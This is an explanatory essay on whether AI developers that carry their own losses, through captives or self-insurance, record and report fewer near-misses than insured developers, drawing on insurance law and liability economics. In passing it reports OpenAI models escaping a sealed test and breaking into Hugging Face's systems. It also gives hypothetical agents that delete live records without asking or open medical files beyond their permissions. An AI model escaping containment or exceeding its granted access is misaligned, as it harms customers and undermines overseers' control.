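# Do AI developers that bear their own risk report fewer near-misses?

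## Who pays when an AI system fails, and what counts as a near-miss

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell systems that write software, answer customers' questions and operate other people's computers. When one of these systems causes damage, the customer, the developer or an insurer pays for it. The largest developers increasingly pay themselves, because insurers sell them only limited cover and they have promised to cover some of their customers' losses. Does a company in that position report fewer of its near-misses, or give them milder labels, than a company whose losses fall on an insurer?

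Near-misses are familiar outside AI. For example, a driver looks down at a phone, drifts across the centre line and swerves back, and the other lane happens to be empty. The same glance ten seconds later might have killed someone, but nobody is hurt, the car is undamaged, and the driver's insurer will never hear about it.

### Whose money pays for a loss

Under outside insurance, the most familiar arrangement, the developer pays a yearly premium and a separate company pays for losses up to a limit. Insurers often set the premium by the firm's own past claims, which is called experience rating. Most large policies also carry a retention, the first part of any loss, which the insured firm pays itself. If a developer's system causes an $80 million loss, and its policy has a $5 million retention and a $50 million limit above that, the developer pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the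 next $50 million, and the developer pays the last $25 million. The developer therefore still pays $30 million despite being insured.

Several firms could own their insurer together. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposed such a mutual for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Members would put their own money at stake and review one another's incidents. The industry as a whole would pay for failures, so no developer would pay alone.

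A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The developer pays premiums to the captive, which pays the developer's claims and often buys some cover of its own from reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. Oil and gas firms pioneered captives some fifty years ago to cover catastrophes such as oil spills, according to Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, and more than 6,000 captives now write about $240 billion in premiums. Unless a reinsurer takes a share, the developer still bears the whole loss. For this reason Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a captive "a balance sheet partition."

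Under self-insurance, the developer sets money aside and pays for losses from that, without a separate company. At the extreme, a firm sets nothing aside and pays from whatever cash it has. A developer bears its own risk when it pays for losses from its own funds, whether by choice or because no insurer will cover them. This includes paying the retention on an insurance policy as well as having no insurance or reserves at all. The degree varies, and most large companies bear some of their own risk.

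Contracts can settle in advance who bears a loss. An indemnity is a promise to pay a customer's losses or legal costs, typically when a third party makes a claim. A warranty is a promise that the product will perform, and that the seller will pay or make good if it does not. Selling an AI system with a warranty is called warranty-backed deployment. Indemnities and warranties shift customers' losses to the developer, which may insure against them. A liability cap leaves more of the loss with the customer. Allen describes the usual AI vendor terms as indemnifying customers against intellectual-property claims and capping most other liability at twelve months of fees.

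### Where AI developers stand

In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of Aon, an insurance broker. The figure is widely repeated but uncertain. Dey, who summarised the story for Reuters, noted that another person put the amount significantly lower and that Reuters could not verify the report. The newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed a captive insurer. Allen writes that Anthropic reportedly explored one too, whereas Dey names only OpenAI. Neither account describes a captive already in operation.

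Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the reported $300 million in cover with the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors. The cover is 0.5% of that amount.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, to settle a class action by authors over copyright, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). Accounts of who paid differ a little. Allen wrote that the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet. Dey wrote that the company was "partly" using its own funds, and Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, wrote that its insurance did not fully pay. "Partly" looks like the safer reading, though the split is unclear, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against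 AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) pointed out.

However, the settlement is a poor guide to what an AI failure costs, because the authors sued over how Anthropic had obtained and used their books, not over anything its model did. The case does show how a leading developer pays when a bill exceeds its insurance.

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, dated October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover the harm (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).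 According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company doubts that insurers have enough expertise or capital.

Companies write risk factors broadly, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the prospectus named, so this one is not a forecast. But it is a public admission, made under securities law, that the company does not expect insurance to be enough for the worst events.

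Both companies still hold traditional business insurance, as Asianet Newsable noted in its account of the same *Financial Times* story. Those policies cover ordinary risks, and OpenAI also has special coverage of perhaps $300 million, or perhaps much less. Each company would pay for losses above its coverage with its own money.

### Unable to buy, or unwilling

A developer can end up in that top layer because nobody will sell it the insurance it wants, or because it prefers to keep the risk.

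There is good evidence for the first reason. Insurers rely on pooling independent losses, such as fires at separate warehouses, but a fault in a widely used AI model could hit thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, whom Allen quotes, described the fear that a single mistake by one provider could become "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers also have little past data from which to price the risk, and they cannot easily check what a developer tells them. These problems keep coverage limits low. Allen finds that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per insured firm, while a Fortune 500 company can buy billions of dollars of cover in an old line such as property.

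Insurers have been excluding AI from their standard policies. The Insurance Services Office writes template wording that many American insurers use, and its optional exclusion for generative AI took effect on January 1, 2026. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year. One proposed by W.R. Berkley would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone would be enough for the policyholder to lose cover for that claim. State regulators approved over 80 percent of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

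The importance of these filings is easy to overstate. Insurers don't have to apply an approved exclusion, and AIG, which obtained one, has no current plans to do so. The exclusions also mainly affect businesses that use AI, such as a hospital or bank with a general liability policy. OpenAI and Anthropic are limited instead by how much capital insurers will commit to a single developer. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether insurers can cover AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyberattacks. They may be right about hospitals and banks, but for developers, getting from $50 million to $1.5 billion would take thirtyfold growth.

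The second reason is that a captive lets a firm keep and invest premiums it would otherwise pay to an outside insurer. Naik reports that the roughly 150 American captives rated by the agency AM Best saved more than $8 billion in five years. Allen writes that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. It seems unlikely that they did so for lack of a willing insurer.

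AI developers cannot buy the insurance they would need for catastrophic losses and multibillion-dollar lawsuits. For smaller losses, it is harder to tell whether they cannot buy more cover or choose not to. Press accounts do not give the premium that OpenAI faced for a larger policy, and at a high enough price the two are hard to separate. The difference matters because new insurance capacity would draw in a developer that wanted cover but not one that preferred to go without.

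### Incidents, near-misses and bugs

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, even if the harm was small. For example, Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information. A harder case is the engineering firm Arup, which lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to fake its executives on video. The AI worked as the fraudsters intended, but the event still counts as an incident because it caused harm.

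A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it might have. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without touching customer data. This was an incident, because a break-in is a harm, and also a near-miss, because the models could have done far more harm once inside.

The words "could have" leave a lot to judgement. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to clear out old test files, and the agent also deletes a folder of live customer records. An engineer notices within minutes and restores the folder from an hour-old backup. One company logs this as "agent misreads folder path", fixes the path handling and closes the ticket. Another records the same event as a near-miss because the agent had permission to delete live data and did so without asking, and only a recent backup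 prevented a permanent loss. Both descriptions are true, but the first leaves out what prevented the loss, so a later count of near-misses would include only the second company's report.

Recording means writing an event down inside the company as something that went wrong. A person or a monitoring program can do this, but an automatic log that no one reads does not quite count. Reporting means telling someone outside the company, such as an insurer, a regulator, a shared database or the public. Filing a claim with the developer's own captive is closer to recording. The captive is legally a separate insurance company, but no outsider learns of the event unless the captive passes the claim on to a reinsurer.

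A company may keep excellent internal records and publish nothing, or announce one dramatic event while hundreds of lesser ones go unrecorded. So a lack of public reports is weak evidence about what a company knows.

Concealment is knowing of an event and not reporting it where a report is due or expected. The company with the unread log concealed nothing, because it did not know of the event, although a company that deliberately avoids reading its logs comes close to concealment. Reclassification is placing an event in a category with a lighter reporting duty or none. It can be honest. For example, a team may log a suspected intrusion on Monday and learn on Wednesday that a colleague was running an authorised test. From outside, that correction looks the same as a convenient change of label, so reclassification is much harder to police than concealment.

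Much of this depends on the reporting threshold, the conditions an event must meet before it must be reported. If the threshold is actual harm, the deleted folder falls below it whether it is called a "bug" or a "near-miss". If the threshold is a serious risk of harm, that label determines whether anyone outside the company hears of it.

### Why near-misses are worth knowing about

Near-misses are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes. A fault that occurs 1,000 times a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm each time, would cause one accident a year on average. After a month, it would have occurred about 83 times, but the chance that it had caused an accident would be only about 8 percent. A company that studies near-misses instead of waiting for accidents would therefore have about 83 cases to learn from, most likely before anyone is hurt.

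In aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976, and pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year, as Allen notes. AI needs such data even more than aviation does, because its record of losses is short and scattered, with amounts ranging from Air Canada's few hundred dollars into the millions.

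People sometimes claim a fixed ratio between near-misses and accidents. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 Frank Bird found a different ratio in some 1.7 million accident reports: one serious injury to 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near-misses. Safety managers concluded that cutting the small events would reduce the large ones in proportion.

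That conclusion has not held up well. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's original files were not available to check, and that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The usual example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries, such as slips and falls, as a sign that the plant was safe, but that rate has little to do with hazards such as the pressure in a distillation tower.

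The same caution applies to AI. Near-misses are evidence about accidents of the same kind, so ten attempted breakouts from a test environment help a good deal in estimating the odds that an agent will escape, while a thousand wrong answers from a chatbot help very little. Even then, the count has to be compared with the amount of use or testing, because ten attempts in a hundred test runs is a different finding from ten in a million. A company with a long list of near-misses may be running a dangerous system, or it may be testing more and looking harder than its rivals.

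## The argument that bearing one's own risk discourages reporting

How many near-misses a company knows about depends partly on how hard it looks. How many it tells others about depends on what it stands to gain or lose by telling them. A developer that bears its own risk may have lost one reason to speak up. The argument that it has rests on four premises:

1. A firm with outside insurance must tell its insurer about trouble, because otherwise the insurer may refuse to pay.
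2. A firm that bears its own risk has no such outsider to tell.
3. Staying silent, or choosing a milder label, saves the firm money.
4. Nothing else, such as a law or a customer's contract, fills the gap.

If all four premises are true, a developer that pays its own losses will report fewer near-misses than an insured developer with the same record, and will file more near-misses as ordinary bugs. The following sections test the premises against the conduct of insurers, self-insured industries, driverless-car companies and AI developers.

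Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. There are exceptions, since a reinsurer behind a captive may hear of the largest claims, and customers sometimes notice a failure before the developer does. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that captives "lack sufficient independence to be a real check on the industry". Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in saying this, but a company's own subsidiary does seem unlikely to be much of a check on it.

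Premise 3, that silence saves money, is more open to dispute. A company that reports a near-miss can't control who reads the report, and customers, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers may all use it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that transparency lowers the liability of responsible developers. One of its examples is cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's developer first so that it can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it. The claim about liability is plausible for a developer whose records show that it acted sensibly. But a developer that ignored three earlier warnings gets no such benefit, and its near-misses are the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

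As for premise 4, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that two public databases of AI incidents rely on volunteers and offer them no incentive to file reports. So such databases don't fill the gap. Laws might fill it, and several are newer than the study.

Even if all four premises hold, the public would not necessarily hear about fewer near-misses. Insurers generally keep what their clients tell them confidential, so a developer that drops its insurance stops sending reports that were private anyway. Losing the insurer's scrutiny may still matter a good deal, because an insurer can ask questions and raise prices.

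### The decision in numbers

Suppose an AI agent is repairing a hospital's billing software and opens a folder of patients' medical records that it has no permission to read. An engineer cuts off its access within the hour and finds no sign that any record left the hospital. Probably none did. But there is a 2% chance that some did, and that patients will later bring a $50 million claim against the developer. (These figures, and all the others in this example, are invented.)

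The developer's insurance would cover the whole claim if the developer told the insurer about the event promptly. Telling the insurer is therefore worth 2% of $50 million, or $1 million. But the insurer will then raise the premium, which costs the developer $0.4 million over the next few years, and the story may leak, which costs another $0.3 million on average. The total cost of $0.7 million is less than the $1 million benefit, so the developer tells the insurer.

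Without insurance, the claim is just as likely and just as large, but reporting can't make anyone else pay it, so the $1 million benefit of reporting disappears. The $0.4 million cost disappears too, because there is no premium to raise. The risk of a leak remains, so telling an outsider would cost the developer $0.3 million and bring it nothing, and it stays silent.

Most large companies fall between these cases because their policies have a retention, so notice protects only the part of the claim that the insurer would pay. With a retention of R million dollars, notice is worth 0.02 × (50 − R) million dollars, and the developer gives notice if that is more than $0.7 million.

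| Retention ($ million) | Insurer's share of the claim ($ million) | Value of giving notice ($ million) | Net gain from giving notice ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 15 | 35 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| No insurance | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

If its retention is above $15 million, the developer doesn't notify its insurer of this near-miss, even though it has a policy. The threshold could be higher, because an insurer that would pay less of the claim has less reason to raise the premium. If the increase shrinks in proportion to the insurer's share, the developer keeps giving notice until the retention reaches $25 million.

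The chance of a claim matters as much as the retention. Even with no retention, giving notice is not financially worthwhile if that chance is below 1.4%, because 1.4% of $50 million is $0.7 million. Many near-misses must be at least that unlikely to lead to claims, so premise 1 can only hold for events that look fairly likely to become claims. The threshold also makes reclassification easy, since an engineer's honest estimate of 1% instead of 2% is enough to keep the insurer from hearing about the event.

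Very large losses are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the policy pays at most $50 million, and the near-miss carries a 0.2% chance of a $500 million claim. The average loss is still $1 million, but giving notice now protects cover worth only 0.2% of $50 million, or $0.1 million, so the insured developer doesn't report. Allen found that specialist AI policies do pay at most around $50 million. Insurance therefore gives a developer the least reason to report the near-misses that could have done the most damage.

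The calculation also oversimplifies by treating a company as one person who adds up costs, but the engineer who cut off the agent's access has probably never seen the insurance policy and may care more about being blamed. It leaves out any trust that a developer earns by admitting its mistakes. If hospitals preferred to buy from developers that did so, and that preference were worth more than $0.3 million to the uninsured developer, it would report without being required to.

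The argument is weaker when a near-miss is so unlikely to lead to a claim that notice is worth little, because the uninsured developer then has less to lose by reporting it than the insured one. If the chance of a claim is 0.5%, an insured developer with no retention loses $0.45 million by giving notice, while the uninsured one loses only the $0.3 million from a possible leak. A modest reward or penalty from a regulator would therefore be enough to get the uninsured developer to report. The later section on reporting duties considers how large a penalty would have to be.

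### Better records, fewer reports

The arithmetic so far covers only whether a company tells outsiders about a near-miss. The company also decides whether to record the event and investigate its cause, and bearing its own risk should make it more likely to do both.

The agent opened the folder because of a fault in how the developer sets permissions, and the same fault probably exists at other hospitals. Suppose the fault has a 3% chance of causing a real leak next year, at a cost of $50 million, and that finding and fixing it costs $0.2 million. A developer that pays its own losses would avoid an expected loss of $1.5 million, so the work is clearly worth doing. An insured developer that pays only the first $5 million of a loss would avoid an expected loss of just $0.15 million. If its premium never changed, it would save money by leaving the fault alone.

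Experience rating closes much of this gap. If a leak would also add $10 million to the developer's premiums over the following years, the developer has $15 million at stake. The repair is then worth $0.45 million to the developer, so it makes the repair.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the general case in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's finding that an uninsured firm under strict liability learns as much about its own risks as is best for society, and then takes the right amount of care. As in the hospital example, ignorance costs the firm money because it spends too little on precautions or spends on the wrong ones.

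Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, Shavell's answer depended on details such as whether courts count a failure to investigate as careless. It is unsettled which rule will govern AI accidents. Trout favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove negligence. A warranty creates something like strict liability by contract, since nobody has to show that the seller was careless. A developer that sells on those terms should therefore want to know why its product fails.

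Bajtelsmit and Thistle added insurance to Shavell's model and found that it can make a firm prefer not to know how risky it is. For example, a developer that has never tested whether its agent is safe or dangerous might pay $3 million a year for insurance. If it runs the tests and the insurer sees the results, its costs are equally likely to fall to $1 million or to rise to $4.8 million, including extra safeguards. Testing would lower its average cost to $2.9 million, but a cautious developer may still prefer a certain $3 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk. They also describe a policy that removes it, in which everyone pays the same premium and a firm that discovers it is dangerous gets back the cost of its extra precautions.

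The effect depends on how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. The model's typical injurer is a risk-averse individual, but a company with billions in the bank would hardly notice gaining or losing $2 million. For the largest AI developers, insurance probably weakens learning in a simpler way, because the insurer can't see whether anyone investigated the fault and so can't charge less to a client who did.

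All of this supports the main objection to the argument. A developer that pays for its own accidents may know more about its near-misses than an insured one but tell fewer people about them.

### When a record becomes evidence

The repair calculation left out the legal risk of keeping records. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that American courts have long allowed plaintiffs to use a company's internal safety reports to prove what it knew. The paper draws on a 1932 case in which a court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though radios were rare on tugs. It argues that an AI developer that ignores its own safety logs is in a worse position than the tugboat owners, who never received the warning.

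Suppose that a written account of the permissions fault raises the chance of a successful claim over the first hospital's records from 2% to 4%. For a developer without insurance, that adds $1 million in expected costs, but writing the account and fixing the fault still leaves it $0.3 million better off. If the chance rises to 5%, the developer ends up $0.2 million worse off, and its lawyers might suggest discussing the fault by phone instead of writing a memo.

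It is easier for the company to fix the fault and write almost nothing about it. The engineer changes the permission settings and closes the ticket with a line about "folder access". That prevents the same accident from happening again, at no legal risk. But the company loses the chance to notice, a year later and with different staff, that this was the fifth permissions fault of its kind. So bearing its own risk gives a company a strong reason to repair faults and a weaker one to keep records that somebody could count.

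Outside insurance does not reliably remove this disincentive, because an insurer that pays for lawsuits can also benefit from fewer written records. Trout reports that some cyber insurers have provided clients with lawyers who, after a break-in, stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described a harsher form of the problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit on the job, even when they break company rules. Arlen and Kraakman note in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that this extends to clerks and truck drivers. A company that polices its staff prevents some crimes but also uncovers others, and prosecutors may get hold of what it finds.

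For example (with invented figures again), suppose that without monitoring there is a 10% chance that an employee commits a crime, a 30% chance that prosecutors discover it, and a $100 million fine. The company's expected fine is $3 million. Monitoring cuts the chance of a crime to 6% but raises the chance of discovery to 60%, so the expected fine rises to $3.6 million even though a crime is less likely. If the fine were $200 million, monitoring would add $1.2 million to the expected fine instead of $0.6 million. Arlen concluded that heavier punishment can lead firms to police themselves less. Arlen and Kraakman later studied schemes that reduce the penalty for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find.

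In AI, the strength of Arlen's effect depends on how much a developer's own investigation uncovers that outsiders would not have found. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer finds out, so an internal inquiry adds little to the developer's exposure. But when an agent reads files it should not have touched and leaves them unchanged, the developer's logs may be the only evidence. Most near-misses are of this second kind, because by definition they cause little or no harm. So Arlen's argument is strongest for near-misses, the events safety researchers would most like to know about.

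Arlen wrote about crimes, but most AI near-misses are not crimes. An ordinary accident usually leads to a claim for damages in proportion to the harm, while a criminal fine can be many times larger. Looking for problems should therefore add less to a developer's expected liability than it does in the cases Arlen considered.

Forcing companies to share what they learn might also lead them to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled a firm that can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If it must publish the result, it investigates less, because bad news would reduce its sales and so the information is worth less to it. If disclosure is voluntary, it investigates more and publishes only good news. Customers are only partly suspicious of a silent firm, because they can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or never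 investigated.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule can be better for society, depending on the costs. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because customers who will be fully compensated have no reason to care how risky the product is. Likewise, a customer with a complete warranty has little reason to ask about near-misses, while one whose contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees has good reason to ask.

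The model may overstate the danger for AI because it assumes that firms pay separately for information about risk, as a drug company pays for a trial. AI developers already monitor their agents' behavior to improve the product and catch intruders, and they would keep doing so under a duty to report. That duty could still make them look less closely at ambiguous cases.

### Losses larger than the company can pay

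The case for better records assumes that the developer bears its own losses, but no developer bears a loss larger than it can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gave the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. The most that person can lose is $30,000, so the remaining $70,000 has no effect on how careful they are. Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court judgment "judgment proof". Shavell showed that, under strict liability, someone with very few assets takes no care, and that care rises with assets.

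Suppose a developer with $20 billion has a near-miss that had a 0.1% chance of becoming a $200 billion catastrophe. The expected harm to the world is $200 million, but the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. If a proper investigation means taking a product off the market for a month, at a cost of $50 million, it would be well worth the money for the world but not for the developer. Paying for its own losses gave the developer good reason to fix the hospital fault, but it gives much less reason to investigate an event like this one, because most of the loss would fall on the victims.

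Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. So even a firm with modest assets has a strong reason to be careful, at least about the precautions a court would think to check.

The same reasoning helps explain why a firm might not want insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to meet. Shavell showed that a risk-neutral firm in this position, one that cares only about average outcomes, buys no cover. So an AI developer facing losses beyond its means may go without insurance even at a fair price. Forcing it to buy cover would not necessarily make it more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that required cover tends to improve care when the insurer can observe how careful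 the firm is, and can weaken care when the insurer can't.

How near AI developers are to this limit depends on their size. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell legal help from AI. Many of them are young and short of funds, and one bad run of lawsuits could exceed what they have. The largest developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do bear their own losses from lawsuits of ordinary size. Anthropic, for example, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement and stayed in business.

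Leading developers may be less able to pay for a catastrophe than their wealth suggests. Much of their worth is what investors think they will earn in future, and Trout warns that a large enough accident, or a collapse in investors' confidence, could leave such a company unable to pay what it owes. One accident could easily create large debts and cause investors' confidence to collapse, so the company could pay some way less than its balance sheet showed the day before.

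### Two developers after the same near-miss

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, are identical except in how they pay for losses. Alder pays the first $5 million of any loss, and its insurance covers the next $45 million. Birch has no insurance and has set aside $50 million of its own money. At each company, an agent opens the folder of medical records, and an engineer cuts the agent off.

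Alder's lawyers notify the insurer, because notice is worth $0.9 million and costs $0.7 million. The insurer asks how many other customers have given the agent the same access. Alder has to check, and finds 41 hospitals. It fixes the settings at all of them, partly because it expects its premium to rise steeply if one of the hospitals has a leak.

Birch receives no letter, but its finance director knows that the company's own reserve would have to pay for the next leak, and so asks the same question and gets the same answer. Birch repairs all 41, perhaps sooner than Alder because it did not wait for a letter. Its lawyers then suggest closing the ticket as "permission settings corrected", which is accurate but omits the medical records and the hour.

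A researcher who searches the public databases a year later finds nothing from either company. But Alder's insurer knows about its case, and if it also covers six other developers, it can ask them whether their agents have the same fault. It could also pass the case on to other insurers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, urge the industry to build a shared incident database for this purpose. Birch's case never reaches an insurer. Birch is no more dangerous than Alder, and its 41 hospitals are as safe as Alder's, but the customers of the other six developers are slightly worse off.

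The gap between Alder and Birch narrows if the hospital's own staff notice the intrusion. An outsider then knows in both cases, and health-privacy law may require the hospital to report it regardless of what either would prefer.

The gap widens if Birch is poor. With only $5 million, Birch can lose no more than that in a leak. The repair is then worth $0.15 million to Birch but costs $0.2 million, so Birch doesn't repair the fault or tell anybody about it.

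## What an outside insurer learns, and what is lost without one

Alder's insurer received a letter and asked the right question about it, but real insurers get few such opportunities. An insurer hears from a client when the client applies for cover, when something goes wrong during the year and when the policy comes up for renewal. It may also send inspectors to its largest clients. Most of these checks don't reveal near-misses.

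### Applying for cover

A company applying for insurance fills in a questionnaire about its revenue, safeguards and past claims. Insurers usually also ask whether anyone at the company knows of an event that could lead to a claim. The answer could reveal a near-miss, but the applicant decides which events count. The developer whose agent opened the hospital's medical records would be wise to mention it, but one whose agent tried and failed to break out of a sealed test can truthfully answer no, because no outsider has grounds to sue.

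A company can lose its cover by giving false answers. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that its staff needed a second proof of identity to log in. According to Travelers, the second check protected only the firewall. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. But a company that closed its ticket as "folder access" and then forgot the matter can sign the form honestly a year later, because it no longer knows of anything to disclose.

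Trout writes that cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires and now scan their clients' systems continuously, and proposes that AI insurers stage attacks on the systems they cover. A scan might well have found that the hospital agent had too many permissions, but it would not have shown that the agent had already used them.

### Giving notice

Premise 1 depends mainly on the notice clause. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites the standard American general liability form, which requires a firm to tell its insurer about an accident that "may result in a claim". As the hospital calculation showed, a firm may gain little by giving notice when a claim is unlikely.

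Specialist policies for technology firms give developers another reason to report events. These policies usually pay for claims that arrive while the policy is running, and they often let a client give notice of an event that has not yet produced a claim. Suppose the agent opens the records in November, the policy ends on December 31 and the patients sue in March. If the developer gave notice in November, the old policy pays. If it didn't, the old policy has expired, and the new insurer can refuse to pay because the developer knew about the event when it applied for cover. The developer then pays the whole loss itself, even though it bought both policies.

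All of this applies only to events with a possible claimant, such as Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into it. If a safeguard had stopped the same models at the edge of the test environment, nobody could have claimed and OpenAI would have had nothing to report to an insurer, although safety researchers could have learned nearly as much from the attempt. Premise 1 is therefore false for near-misses that stay inside the developer's own systems.

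Insurers can miss AI's role even in incidents that cause real harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that the attacker used AI.

Notice of an incident also rarely spreads beyond the insurer's claims staff and lawyers and, if the sum is large, a reinsurer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists how the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents: from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that the agents breached and government evaluators. Insurers aren't on the list. They keep clients' affairs confidential, so their absence is little evidence of what they knew privately, but it does suggest that the public would learn no less without them.

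### Renewing the policy

At renewal, the insurer reviews the claims it has paid. In a simple form of experience rating, the premium is a weighted average of the firm's own average yearly losses and the average for similar firms. Suppose similar firms lose $1 million a year, this firm has lost $3 million a year, and the insurer gives the firm's own record a weight of 30%. Before expenses and profit, the premium is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1, or $1.6 million. If the insurer averages over five years, one more $1 million claim raises the firm's own average by $200,000. That adds $60,000 a year to the premium for five years, or $300,000 in all.

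Under that formula, a firm always gains by filing a claim, because it collects $1 million and pays back $0.3 million. A near-miss that cost nothing adds nothing to the average, so it doesn't raise the premium. If the premium rises anyway, as in the hospital example, it is because the person pricing the policy has heard about the event and become nervous.

Other schemes add a fixed surcharge for each claim, and these do discourage reporting. For example, a driver might pay the first $500 of any repair, plus an extra $300 a year for three years after a claim, or $900 in total. If a repair costs $1,200, the insurer would pay only $700, so the driver is better off paying the whole bill. Filing is worthwhile only for repairs above $1,400.

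Drivers sometimes don't claim for a small loss because they want to keep the discount, or bonus, for a claim-free record. Actuaries call this "bonus hunger". Jean Lemaire showed in *La soif du bonus* (1977) how to calculate the loss below which a driver should not claim. In *Better Safe than Sorry?* (2008), Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil found in Dutch car insurance records that claims responded to how much a driver stood to lose by making one. Some of that response may be safer driving, which is hard to distinguish from unreported accidents using claims records alone. Employers face the same temptation not to report workplace injuries.

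Insurers share some of their claims data. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the organisations PERILS and CyberAcuView have begun to pool data on losses from cyberattacks. According to the newsletter AI Frontiers, American insurers must also send the Treasury aggregated, anonymous data on terrorism risk.

The best example comes from medicine. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded malpractice insurers to share their files on closed claims. Its Closed Claims Project found that breathing problems, many of them preventable with better monitoring, were the largest source of injury. Trout and colleagues cite the project as a precedent for AI insurers. But the project studied only claims, so it left out near-misses, such as patients whom a nurse rescued in time.

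### Inspections

An inspector can find events that nobody reported. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Inspections are expensive, and Trout reports, from conversations with people in the industry, that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of them. The specialist AI policies that Allen described are well below that, so few AI developers are likely to have an inspector read their logs.

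### Why insurers put up with missing reports

In cyber insurance, an insurer's interest in keeping damaging records out of court can influence how a break-in is investigated. The victim typically hires a lawyer, often from a list that its insurer has approved, and the lawyer hires the technical investigators. American courts generally let a company withhold legal advice and documents prepared for a lawsuit from the other side, so an investigation run through a lawyer is more likely to stay secret. Lawyers lost confidence in this protection in 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an investigator's report on its data breach.

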